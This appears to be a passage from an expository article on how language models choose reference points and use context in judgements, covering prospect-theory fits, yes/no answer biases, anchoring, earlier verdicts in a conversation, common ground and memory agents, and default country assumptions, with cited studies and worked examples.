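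A model that fails this test is responding partly to position, so its answer in a single order is poor evidence of any standard. Passing doesn't show which standard the model uses, because it could consistently compare the flats by total rent, rent per room or rent as a share of the user's income.

Role swaps need some care when the question is "how much" rather than "which". A flat that rents for $1,500 is 50% more expensive than one that rents for $1,000, but the second is only 33% cheaper than the first, because each percentage is relative to the other flat's rent. A model that calls the first flat "much more expensive" and the second "somewhat cheaper" may be doing the arithmetic correctly. Role swaps also work for factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer.

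### Inferring the reference point from choices

A model's choices can also be evidence of a reference point, even if it never uses a word such as "high". Prospect theory counts an outcome as a gain if it is above the reference point *r* and as a loss if it is below. Losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. A common formula for the value of an outcome *x* is:

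$$v(x) = \begin{cases} (x - r)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge r \\ -\lambda\,(r - x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < r \end{cases}$$

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means loss aversion, which gives the curve a kink at the reference point, where it suddenly becomes steeper on the loss side. We can therefore locate the reference point by finding the kink.

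A single choice can't locate it. Suppose a landlord offers a tenant either $45 off next month's rent or a coin toss for $100 off, and an assistant recommends the sure $45. If the reference point is the present rent, the recommendation implies that α is below about 0.87. If it is the sure discount, as in Mellers and Yin's theory, an unlucky toss counts as a loss, and the recommendation could come from loss aversion alone, with λ above about 1.22. (Both calculations take the 50% chance at face value.)

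Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, tried to solve this problem for people. They gave 70 choices between gambles to 139 students and employees of a university in Moldova. A third of the participants played one of their choices for real money, and their average winnings were more than half the average weekly salary. The researchers estimated how many people used each of six possible reference points. The table below applies each one to a choice between gamble A, which pays 100 or 0 with equal chances, and gamble B, which pays 75 with a 25% chance and 25 otherwise.

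| Rule | Reference point in this choice | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| MaxMin: the most the person can be sure of getting | 25 | 30% |
| The gamble itself: each outcome compared with the others the same gamble could have produced | varies with the outcome | 20% |
| MinMax: the smaller of the two top prizes | 75 | 10% |
| Expected value of each gamble | 50 for A, 37.5 for B | 6% |
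| The most probable payoff | 25 | 1% |

In this example, MaxMin and the most probable payoff give the same reference point, so the choice can't distinguish between these two rules. Baillon and colleagues used a computer search to pick 70 choices that overlapped as little as possible. Even so, they could assign only 107 of the 139 people to one rule with a probability of at least 50%.

The fitted rules predicted about 70% of the choices that the researchers had held back. This is about as good as could be expected, because people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only 69% of the time. The same two rules led under other assumptions, though the exact shares were less stable. When the researchers removed distorted probabilities from the two rules that give each gamble its own reference point, the share for "the gamble itself" fell to 10% and the share for MaxMin rose to 44%.

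Every payoff in the experiment was positive, so a person whose reference point is the status quo faces no losses in any of the 70 choices. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which applies a similar model to the same data, points out that λ then drops out of the calculation. The experiment therefore couldn't measure loss aversion for these people.

### Prospect theory fitted to language models

Researchers who fit prospect theory to language models usually assume a reference point rather than estimate it. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets it to zero for all seven of its models and then estimates the other parameters. If a model instead used the largest amount it could be sure of getting, as many people in Moldova did, this method would count some of its losses as gains and distort the estimates of α and λ.

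Wang and colleagues' estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 for two small models to 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.63 in an earlier study of people. A value of 0.01 would mean that losses barely affected the model's choices, but the researchers treat it as a sign of irregular choices. The value of exactly 4.00 may also be a limit of the fitting procedure. By the researchers' tests, prospect theory did not describe the choices of two of the seven models well enough to interpret. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told not to calculate expected values, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use.

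A newer set of estimates of λ is less scattered. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found values between 0.88 and 1.59 in the gambling choices of nine models, which means little or no loss aversion. When the models rated single outcomes in separate prompts, most rated gains more strongly than losses, but this changed when they saw the outcomes together.

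A model's loss aversion also depends on the text that precedes the question. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o and a Qwen model coin tosses with a fixed prize of $6 and different possible losses. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and they take the midpoint, 1.35. Before the questions, they showed the models the abstract of one of three scientific reviews, which put people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. The models' loss aversion followed the number in the abstract, even when the abstract called loss aversion a bias.

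Sometimes the data can't separate the parameters even in principle. Ge and colleagues' standard model includes a number β for how *decisive* a chooser is, meaning how reliably it picks the option it values more:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[V(A) - V(B)]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *V* is the overall value of a gamble. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the values of both gambles, and the choices depend only on β times λ. A model with a β of 3 and a λ of 2 would make the same choices as one with a β of 2 and a λ of 3, so more gambles of this kind wouldn't help to tell them apart. Ge and colleagues therefore replaced the two parameters with separate measures of decisiveness for gains and for losses, and used their ratio as a stand-in for loss aversion.

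A model may choose differently when a choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains, but this doesn't necessarily show that its reference point has shifted. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models scenarios with three options of equal expected value. In a scenario about a coach with two minutes left in a championship game, the models chose the safest tactic 89% of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest one 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. In a scenario about changing careers, the models were instead more cautious when facing losses. Payne reports that the prospect-theory pattern disappeared when the choices were purely mathematical. The sports result may have a simpler explanation than a shifted reference point, because a coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left has little to gain from playing safe.

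This approach fails for a model that maximises expected value. In that case α and λ are both 1, so the value of an outcome is just *x* − *r* and the curve has no kink. The same *r* is subtracted from both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ge and colleagues found that the reasoning models among the leading systems chose much as an expected-value maximiser would, so their choices between gambles may be no help in finding the standard they use when they call a rent high.

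### Answer habits that look like a standard

Suppose a model is slightly biased toward answering "no". It will switch to "yes" at a higher rent when asked "Is this rent high?", and the researcher will overestimate its threshold. She can check by also asking "Is this rent normal or low?" If the crossing is $1,400 for the first question and $1,200 for the second, the best estimate of the threshold is $1,300, with the bias shifting each crossing by $100. The match between the $1,400 crossing and Arden's most expensive fifth would then be a coincidence.

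Dong and colleagues corrected for the preference for "no" by also asking the reverse question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, that preference amounted to 3 to 4 points on their scale from −3 to +3, and the threshold was close to the correct value of zero. These four models had looked reluctant to act mostly because they favoured the word "no". The other 12 were still reluctant after the correction.

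Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several such habits in an experiment with 1.35 million trials. Ten models, in 23 configurations, judged 20 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to cause harm or break a rule for a greater good. Huang first asked for ratings on numerical scales and used them to estimate each model's view of each dilemma. He then asked yes/no questions in four versions, combining "approve" or "oppose" with "yes" or "no" printed first. Changing "approve" to "oppose" shows whether a model favours the word "no", and changing the printed order shows whether it favours the first option.

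"Yes" is both a word and a verdict, so these four versions can't separate a liking for the word from a liking for affirmative answers in general. Huang therefore ran another set in which the answers were labelled A and B, and varied the question, the printed order and the meaning of the letters independently. His model of the answers is:

$$P = \sigma\big((\theta \pm m)/s\big)$$

The parameter θ measures how strongly the model's ratings favor one course of action over the other, from −1 to +1, with zero as a tie. The parameter *m* is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and its sign flips when the form flips. The parameter *s* is how gradually the answer changes as θ crosses zero. In the rent example, θ would be the distance between the rent and the threshold, and *m* would be the $100 preference for "no".

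Such habits are easy to miss when a model's view is strong. If *m* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, a model that leans only slightly towards one course (θ = 0.1) endorses it 88% of the time with one form of the question and 27% with the other. With a strong view (θ = 0.9), it endorses the course 99.8% and 95% of the time, although the habit is the same size.

Huang found at least one such habit in every configuration, though the kind varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest yes/no bias, −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, though this figure comes from fewer usable answers than planned. Most of the bias, −0.70, was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, at −0.08, but with lettered answers it had a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, regardless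 of its letter or the order of the options.

A small bias can also have different causes. Almost all the dilemmas were close calls for GPT-5.4 Mini, so any habit would easily have shown up in its answers, and its near-zero *m* suggests that it is robust. Only three dilemmas were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and the fit suggests that its overall bias was small because two large, opposite habits mostly cancelled out.

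The formula assumes that both forms of a question shift the answer by the same amount, and that "oppose" is the exact opposite of "approve". Each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas, however many times Huang repeated them, and none involves a quantity such as rent. The method should work for questions about quantities, but the habits may differ in size.

Researchers can avoid most of these habits by letting models state their decisions in their own words instead of asking for a "yes", a "no" or a letter. Huang did this and had a second model classify the decisions. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the results correlated well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). For rents, an assistant could write its usual reply and a second model could record whether the assistant called the rent high.

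### Standards that predict the same answers

The most expensive fifth fit best in the comparison of standards for Arden and Belmont, but the table left out at least one plausible alternative. A threshold of $400 above the city's typical rent would be $1,400 in Arden and $2,400 in Belmont, exactly where the most expensive fifth begins in each city. Distinguishing these two standards would require calls about a third city, because more calls about Arden and Belmont couldn't do it. If the third city's typical rent were $1,500 and its most expensive fifth began at $2,100, the $400 standard would predict a crossing at $1,900 and the other would predict one at $2,100. Whichever standard fit better might still match another in all three cities, such as the rent that four fifths of local households can't afford.

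Dong and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. Their models began answering "yes" at a score of zero, where the tool leaves things no better than before, although the rule required some improvement. Every question with that score described a tool that slightly overshoots its goal, so the question set can't show whether the models accept any action that does no harm or count a slight overshoot as a success.

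Some possible reference points are hard to tell apart even with new cases. If the typical national rent is $1,400, a model that compares every flat with that rent will behave just like one that learned in training to treat rents above $1,400 as high. The researcher could tell the model that rents across the country have doubled and see whether its threshold for a high rent moves. If it does, the model may already have been using the national rent, or it may have adopted the new figure because it was in the prompt. Asking the model which standard it used would give only a stated reference point, which may differ from the one behind its judgements.

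## Reference points taken from the prompt

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she pays $900 a month in rent and then asks whether $1,500 is high. If the assistant uses her present rent as the standard, the result is contrast, and $1,500 seems higher the less she pays now. If the assistant's answer merely moves toward $900, the result is assimilation. For example, when asked what a flat in her city should cost, the assistant might give a lower estimate simply because it has just read "900".

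A little assimilation is reasonable here, because her rent is some evidence about rents in her city. It would be a mistake if the 900 were a listing's reference code.

It is reasonable for a model to use a reference point from the prompt when it bears on what the user wants to know. People usually mention things because they matter, and an assistant that ignored the user's present rent would be less helpful. But the comparison is not justified when a number in the prompt is labelled as random, or when the user's stated goal makes the comparison irrelevant. Researchers have tested both kinds of case.

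### A starting level for "slightly more"

If a prompt gave a starting level and asked for "slightly more", a model would be wrong to ignore that level. Tabach tested ten such words on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a total of 6,620 runs, using prompts with ten starting levels from 0% to 89% and prompts with no starting level.

When the prompt gave no starting level, the ten words produced only five different medians. The four weak words all gave 50%, and the strongest two gave 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model took it as a call for restraint. The model seems to have treated the words as levels on a scale from 0 to 100, not as changes from a starting level. However, Tabach didn't test a plain "increase innovation", so 50% may be this model's response to any request for more.

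When the prompt gave a starting level, that level explained far more of the variation in the answers than the word did (0.782 against 0.079, where 1 would be all of it). The two figures come from separate tests, so they aren't shares of one total. The difference is also less striking than it looks, because if a model always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "substantially", its answers would still depend mostly on the starting level, even though each word had a fixed meaning.

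The gap between weak and strong words is better evidence that the meanings changed. It shrank from about 40 points at the lowest starting levels to 5 points at 50% and nothing at 75%. For starting levels up to 25%, the word explained 65% of the variation and the level 13%. For levels from 32% to 75%, the word explained 7% and the level 88%. (Tabach chose where to split the data after seeing the results.)

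The upper limit seems to have become a second reference point at 89%. The weak words still produced small increases. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs at temperature zero, and the model usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" produced no change in 29 runs, but "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%.

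The good-listener defence explains part of this, since a person who heard "substantially more" about something already at 89% would also hesitate. But 75% leaves room for a 25-point increase, and it's hard to see why "slightly" and "drastically" should both mean 80%. The defence also doesn't explain why "dramatically" and "drastically" should have opposite effects.

The experiment covers only one small model, one task and requests for increases. Nobody has checked Tabach's own ranking of the ten words against how people use them, and people might treat "slightly" and "marginally" as equivalent too.

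### Rating amounts alone and together

A list of items can supply a standard even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Marks and Vollberg told models that they had a 50% chance of winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12, and asked them to rate how they would feel about the win or the loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one at a time with their earlier answers in view, and all together in one list.

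The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of gains, and a matching one to losses:

$$\text{rating} = \beta x^{\rho}$$

Here *x* is the amount in pounds, β is the rating for £1, and ρ is the exponent, which measures how curved the ratings are. A £10 win gets ten times the rating of a £1 win if ρ is 1, but only 1.6 times if ρ is 0.2. The last two columns of this table give the ratings for two wins, calculated from the fitted curves.

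| How the model saw the amounts | Exponents, both models, gains and losses | Kimi K2.5: £1 win, £10 win | GPT-5 nano: £1 win, £10 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 18, 29 | 27, 39 |
| One at a time, earlier answers in view | 0.34–0.56 | 11, 40 | 21, 46 |
| All in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 5, 42 | 2, 15 |

When a model sees £1 alone, nothing in the prompt shows how large the amounts can get, so its standard has to come from training, and winning any money seems to count as fairly good. When it sees £1 in the list, it can tell that £1 is one of the smaller amounts and £12 is the largest. Kimi's fitted curve gives a £12 win a rating of 50, the top of the scale, as if the model had stretched the scale to fit the list.

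GPT-5 nano's ratings in the list were just as close to a straight line, but its curve reaches only about 18 for £12. It may sometimes have copied the amounts, rating a £10 win as 10, which would produce a straight line without any comparison. One of the study's quality checks tested for this, and GPT-5 nano's joint ratings were the only ones where the checks flagged more than a negligible number of answers. Removing the flagged answers didn't change the conclusions.

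Marks and Vollberg also point out that in the joint condition the model writes all its ratings as one short numbered list, a format that could by itself encourage it to spread them out. Their best evidence that comparison matters is therefore the middle condition, which kept to one rating per prompt and still raised the exponents. The averages for that condition hide a lot of variation, since some runs gave nearly straight lines and others almost a single step. A second experiment, about share prices, repeated the pattern, with exponents rising from 0.26–0.43 to 0.52–0.68 and then to 0.98–0.99.

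The straighter ratings aren't necessarily better. Someone who supplies a list and a scale probably wants to see the differences between the items, so a good listener would spread the ratings out. But a reader who later saw only "£12: +50" would conclude that the model can't imagine any greater happiness than winning £12. A simple follow-up would be to add £1,000 to the list. If the model rates amounts relative to the list's range, its rating for £12 should fall to almost zero.

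### Values learned in one pair and used in another

A standard that works in one comparison can cause errors in the next. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) showed this with a *bandit task*, in which a player learns from experience which slot machines pay best. The task had eight machines in four fixed pairs. One pair paid $15 and $18 on average, the next $21 and $24, and so on up to $33 and $36. The model chose from each pair five times, and every prompt listed all the payouts so far. Then the researchers re-paired the machines.

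In a choice between the $18 machine and the $21 machine, the wrong choice costs $3 per play, or about $30 over ten plays. But the $18 machine had paid more than the machine it was previously paired with, while the $21 machine had paid less than its own partner. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs, although the prompt still listed every payout it needed to choose correctly. It mostly chose correctly when the gap was wider, picking the $27 machine over the $18 one in 80% of runs. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, did no better than chance on the $3 gaps.

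A second paper, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, covers five such tasks and four models, and describes the error with a formula:

$$v = (1 - \omega)A + \omega R$$

*A* is a payout's position, from 0 to 1, in the range of all payouts shown to the model so far. *R* is its position among the payouts in that round, so in a pair the better machine gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. The parameter ω is the weight on *R*, the local comparison.

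Suppose for simplicity that each machine always pays its average, so that payouts run from $15 to $36. The $18 machine then has an *A* of 0.14 and an *R* of 1, while the $21 machine has an *A* of 0.29 and an *R* of 0. If ω is zero, the $21 machine correctly scores higher. The order reverses once ω exceeds 0.125, so even a small weight on the local comparison can cause the error. The $18 machine would score higher than the $27 one only if ω exceeded 0.3.

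The fitted ω averaged 0.13 across the tasks and models when the prompt only listed the payouts, and 0.26 when it also stated each comparison, for instance that one machine had paid $4 more than the other. Stating the comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the new pairs from 77% to 73%. There was a clear bias in two of the five tasks with the plain list, and in four of the five tasks with the explicit comparisons.

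The researchers also measured how many of the 3,072 units in the last hidden layer of Gemma-7B, a small model without chat training, tracked how the machines had compared with their old partners. The share rose from 3% with the plain list to 72% with explicit comparisons, while the share that tracked the actual difference in payouts fell from 19% to 2%.

The good-listener defence doesn't apply to this error, because the prompt said that the goal was to win as much money as possible, and a machine's earlier pairing has no bearing on that. The models could also do much better with different prompts. When Hayes and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, it picked the $21 machine over the $18 one in 97% of runs. It did so in 87% of runs when the prompt listed each payout on its own line instead of grouping the machines in pairs.

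These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the re-pairing test on current ones. The error may be smaller now, since a model that reasons before it answers may estimate the payouts without being asked. In Marks and Vollberg's 2026 experiments, five of the nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value. But those prompts stated the odds and the amounts, so the models had no earlier pairings to learn from. An agent that has spent an hour comparing suppliers two at a time is in a situation closer to the slot-machine task.

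### Numbers that should not matter

A random number is the clearest case of context that a good listener would ignore. In the random-generator version of the anchoring experiment from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, the high number is 1.5 times the true answer, and the low one is the true answer divided by 1.5. The size of the effect is then:

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

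An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had an index of about 0.95. If the true answer were 100, the anchors would be 67 and 150, and an index of 0.95 could mean estimates of 68 and 147, close to the anchors themselves. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, which would put the two estimates about 3% apart. The index was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

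The low figures may partly reflect the use of factual questions, since a model that can answer from memory doesn't need to rely on the anchor. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for a proper test. So these results don't show how a current model would behave on a question it can't answer from memory, such as a fair price for a particular second-hand bicycle. Some earlier studies found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, but another found that the stronger GPT models stayed susceptible even when told to ignore the anchor.

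Fixes don't carry over well from one model to another. Asking for five weighted guesses instead of one cut Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

The same paper includes an experiment on everyday decisions that separates relevant from irrelevant context. The models judged how likely one of two options was to be better for a person. In some prompts, one option carried a label such as "default", with an explanation that the label was assigned at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option. The random labels barely changed the judgements of several models, but the advice shifted the judgements of all six configurations by more than 5 percentage points. In this experiment, the models behaved much as they should according to the defence.

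Irrelevant numbers often affect the answers of older and smaller models, but unevenly. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six such models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on questions like the one about African countries in the United Nations. High anchors mostly raised the average answer, by amounts that varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. A model whose answers shifted towards the high anchor did not always show a larger contribution from the anchor.

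### Where anchoring happens in the network

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traces anchoring in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: a Qwen model, a Llama model, and the instruction-trained version of each. The prompts begin with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that shows a number, then ask a factual question with nine possible answers. The comparison prompts replace the number with a row of X's. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, high numbers moved the average answer up by 20% of the range of the options, and low numbers moved it down by 14%. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the shifts were only 2% and 6%.

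To find the pathway, the researchers ranked the connections between the network's components by how much each seemed to carry the anchor's effect. They then ran the prompt without the anchor, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and overwrote the rest with values from the anchored run. If the model still answers as it does without the anchor, the connections they kept must carry most of the effect.

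The important connections were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Other researchers had found anchoring in fairly shallow layers, so its location seems to depend on the model family. Low and high anchors used much the same pathway. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections chosen for one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Connections chosen in a model with instruction training often worked much less well in the version without it, and vice versa, at least for low anchors.

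A shared pathway for high and low anchors fits better with the model becoming more likely to choose a number it has just read than with it comparing the answer to the anchor. To make that comparison, the model would have to work out whether the answer lay above or below the anchor, whereas favouring a recently read number could use the same pathway in both cases. The multiple-choice format makes this second explanation especially plausible because the anchor was always one of the nine options. The model could shift towards the anchor by matching it to the number in the prompt, without changing its estimate of the true answer. Leaving the anchor out of the options would help to distinguish the two explanations.

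### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Models also judge essays, code and other models' answers, and their prompts often include earlier judgements. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a model may see a revised text together with the previous draft's score.

Other people's opinions tend to produce assimilation. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), an endorsement from readers moved every model towards the endorsed text in every task, and feedback from readers or a previous judge raised scores in every configuration. The direction of the endorsement mattered more than the presence of extra information. Giving such opinions some weight might be reasonable, but a user who wants an independent second judgement wouldn't want them to influence the result.

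A model's own earlier answers have less consistent effects. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the prediction that models become more confident when they can see what they said before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead became less confident, with its stated confidence on open-ended questions falling from about 87% to 78% over five turns. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change.

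The largest of these experiments, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), made about 84,000 calls to 12 models. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. In 15% of the combinations of model, item and history, the history changed the model's most common answer. Answers shifted about three times as much on items that the model had answered inconsistently in a fresh conversation as on those it had answered consistently. Five earlier items had about the same effect as fifty.

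The direction of the effect is harder to establish. Temkit concludes that history pulls verdicts towards whichever answer has been more common, which would be assimilation. But the paper defines a positive score as a move towards the more common answer, and the average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.113. By that definition, "no" became 11 percentage points less likely. "No" also became 10 points less likely after evenly split histories, while "yes" became 5 points more likely after mostly-"yes" ones. In a separate test that read the probability of "yes" directly from two small models, that probability rose after both kinds of one-sided history, which is consistent with this reading.

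If the definition is right, any history made the models more lenient, and a run of "no" did so more than a run of "yes". The stronger effect of "no" looks like contrast. The histories came from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a run of "no" was also a run of bad code or unhealthy meals, which would make a borderline item look better. Graeber and Enke's rule for people predicts that bad earlier items (inputs) make the next one look better, while earlier "no" verdicts (outputs) make another "no" more likely. Temkit's design can't separate these effects, because the items and the verdicts changed together. Attaching "no" to good items and "yes" to bad ones would separate them.

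The size of the effect is also uncertain. About 7% of the replies contained no clear yes or no, and the average effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about what those replies meant.

Whether an assistant should use earlier verdicts depends on why they are in the prompt. A teacher who shows an assistant ten marked essays before an eleventh probably wants it marked to the standard those marks show. A company that puts eleven job applications through one conversation to save money has given no such instruction, and the last applicant's result shouldn't depend on the other ten. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item in cases like the company's.

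## What a model assumes when no context is shared

Starting a new conversation stops earlier items from acting as standards, but it also removes any standard the user wanted the assistant to keep. Without that standard, Tabach's model used 50% instead, whereas a person would have known the starting level or could have asked.

### Common ground and the word "usual"

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used the idea of common ground to explain how people can leave so much unsaid. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, illustrate it with the question "How old is the king of France?" The question *presupposes* that France has a king rather than asserting it, meaning the speaker treats this as something both people already accept. A listener who isn't sure may adopt the belief, which linguists call *accommodation*.

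"This is riskier than usual" similarly presupposes that there is a usual level of risk and that the reader knows which level the writer means. A reader who doesn't know will probably supply her own, much as a listener supplies a comparison class for "tall", and may never notice that the writer meant a different one.

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground, a process called *grounding*. On his account, a remark becomes part of the common ground only when both people have enough evidence that the other has understood and accepted it. That evidence can be an "OK" or a question such as "Than my normal route?"

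Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether language models object to false presuppositions by putting 882 questions about German political parties to GPT-4o and two small open models. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD doesn't favour permanent border controls. The AfD does favour them, but Llama-3-8B replied that many voters were angry about the party's opposition. The researchers conclude that the models had serious difficulty rejecting false beliefs of this kind. A user can presuppose a false standard of comparison just as easily, for example by asking how much riskier cycling is than "the usual one-in-ten chance" of an accident, though the study included no questions about such standards.

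### Three ways for context to be missing

Suppose a woman normally cycles to work along a canal path. Tomorrow she wants to take the main road, and rain is forecast. She asks an assistant about the ride and gets the answer "This is riskier than usual." Whether "usual" refers to the same thing for both of them depends on the information each has.

If this is her first message and it mentions only the main road and the rain, the assistant has no information about the canal path. If it calls the road riskier, it can only mean riskier in the rain than on a dry day. She is likely to compare the road with her usual ride and conclude that it is riskier than the canal path. Both claims may be true, but the difference in risk could be small in one case and large in the other.

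If she did mention the canal path, she and the assistant can share a standard, but readers who see only the answer can't. Suppose she forwards it to her brother, who cycles on the main road every day. He takes "usual" to mean the main road on a normal day, and concludes that tomorrow's weather must be unusually bad. He can't tell from the sentence that he is wrong. Readers have the same problem when a company stores a model's risk ratings in a spreadsheet without the prompts that produced them.

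Context can also disappear between sessions. In March, the woman and the assistant agree that "usual" will mean the canal path. By June, a summary has replaced that conversation, and it contains only the fact that she cycles to work. The assistant now takes "usual" to mean a typical cycle commute, while she still means the canal path. This misunderstanding is the hardest to catch, because she has good reason to believe they share a standard.

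### Presuming common ground instead of building it

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), an early study of how models handle such gaps, compared what models and people said next in the same conversations. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question. Those models are now several generations old.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with OpenAI models, drawn from the public WildChat collection and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs. In a third set of conversations, where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns.

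The models and the human assistants differed more in how often they guessed wrong. Users corrected the models in 18% of their turns and the human assistants in 3%. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differed across the three collections. They suggest that people playing an assistant need to ask few questions because they guess better, or because their tasks leave less to guess.

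Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat, such as "What causes tailbone pain?" A model had to ask a question when one was needed and otherwise just answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. But the researchers chose the messages using a second model that predicted how users would react, and its predictions were only somewhat better than chance. They kept messages for which the prediction had come true, so "needed" mostly means that one particular user went on to correct the assistant or ask for more. Newer models may ask questions more often than these did.

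The best evidence on context lost between sessions comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of past conversations and act on the user's behalf. In one of its 160 scenarios, the agent offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking first. The user accepts the offer in one version and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second, and it scores a point only if it does both.

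Among four models and four existing memory systems, the best combination scored 23%. The same models scored 3% to 14% when given the whole conversation, so losing it was only part of the problem. Stating whether the user had accepted each offer helped more, raising one model's score from 7% to 41%. When that model had the full history, a separate record of what the user had accepted and a check before each important action raised its score from 6% to 56%.

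When two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored an offer that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, which made the error permanent. Chen and colleagues tested arrangements about actions, but an arrangement about a reference point could go wrong in the same way. For example, if an assistant offered to compare every route with taking the bus and the user never replied to the offer, the assistant might record in its memory that she wants those comparisons. Such silence is common. In WildChat, users gave no response to 24% of the assistants' proposals.

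### Which country fills the gap

Most research on what models assume about users has measured their default answers rather than the default standards they use to make comparisons. For example, a model that gives the American emergency number has assumed a country without comparing anything. A model that assumes the user is American may well judge her rent by American standards too, but showing this would take separate evidence.

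In many of these tests, models default to a Western context. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalisation, found that models given no information about the user mostly answered location-sensitive questions as if she lived in the United States or another Western country, and didn't ask where she was.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, show that the default also depends on the prompt's language. They gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". None of the prompts named a country, and each appeared in English and in Chinese under three system prompts. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each one described.

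With no system prompt, 24% of the English answers described only American rules, while 72% covered several countries or stayed general. In Chinese, 51% described only China's rules. When the system prompt required a single answer, the American share in English rose to 75%, while the Chinese share in Chinese was almost unchanged at 53%. So without that requirement, the models defaulted to one country's rules less often in English than in Chinese. The direction was the same in all seven models, three of which come from Chinese developers. A Chinese speaker who works in Toronto could therefore be told about the wrong country's labour law because she wrote in her first language.

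Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of the responses included the American answer. Some of these matches are coincidental, because countries can share an answer (the researchers list 21 as the drinking age in both the United States and Indonesia). They estimate that coincidence would produce a match in 26% of responses, which leaves a gap of 24 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from responses that list several countries, since a longer list is more likely to include the United States.

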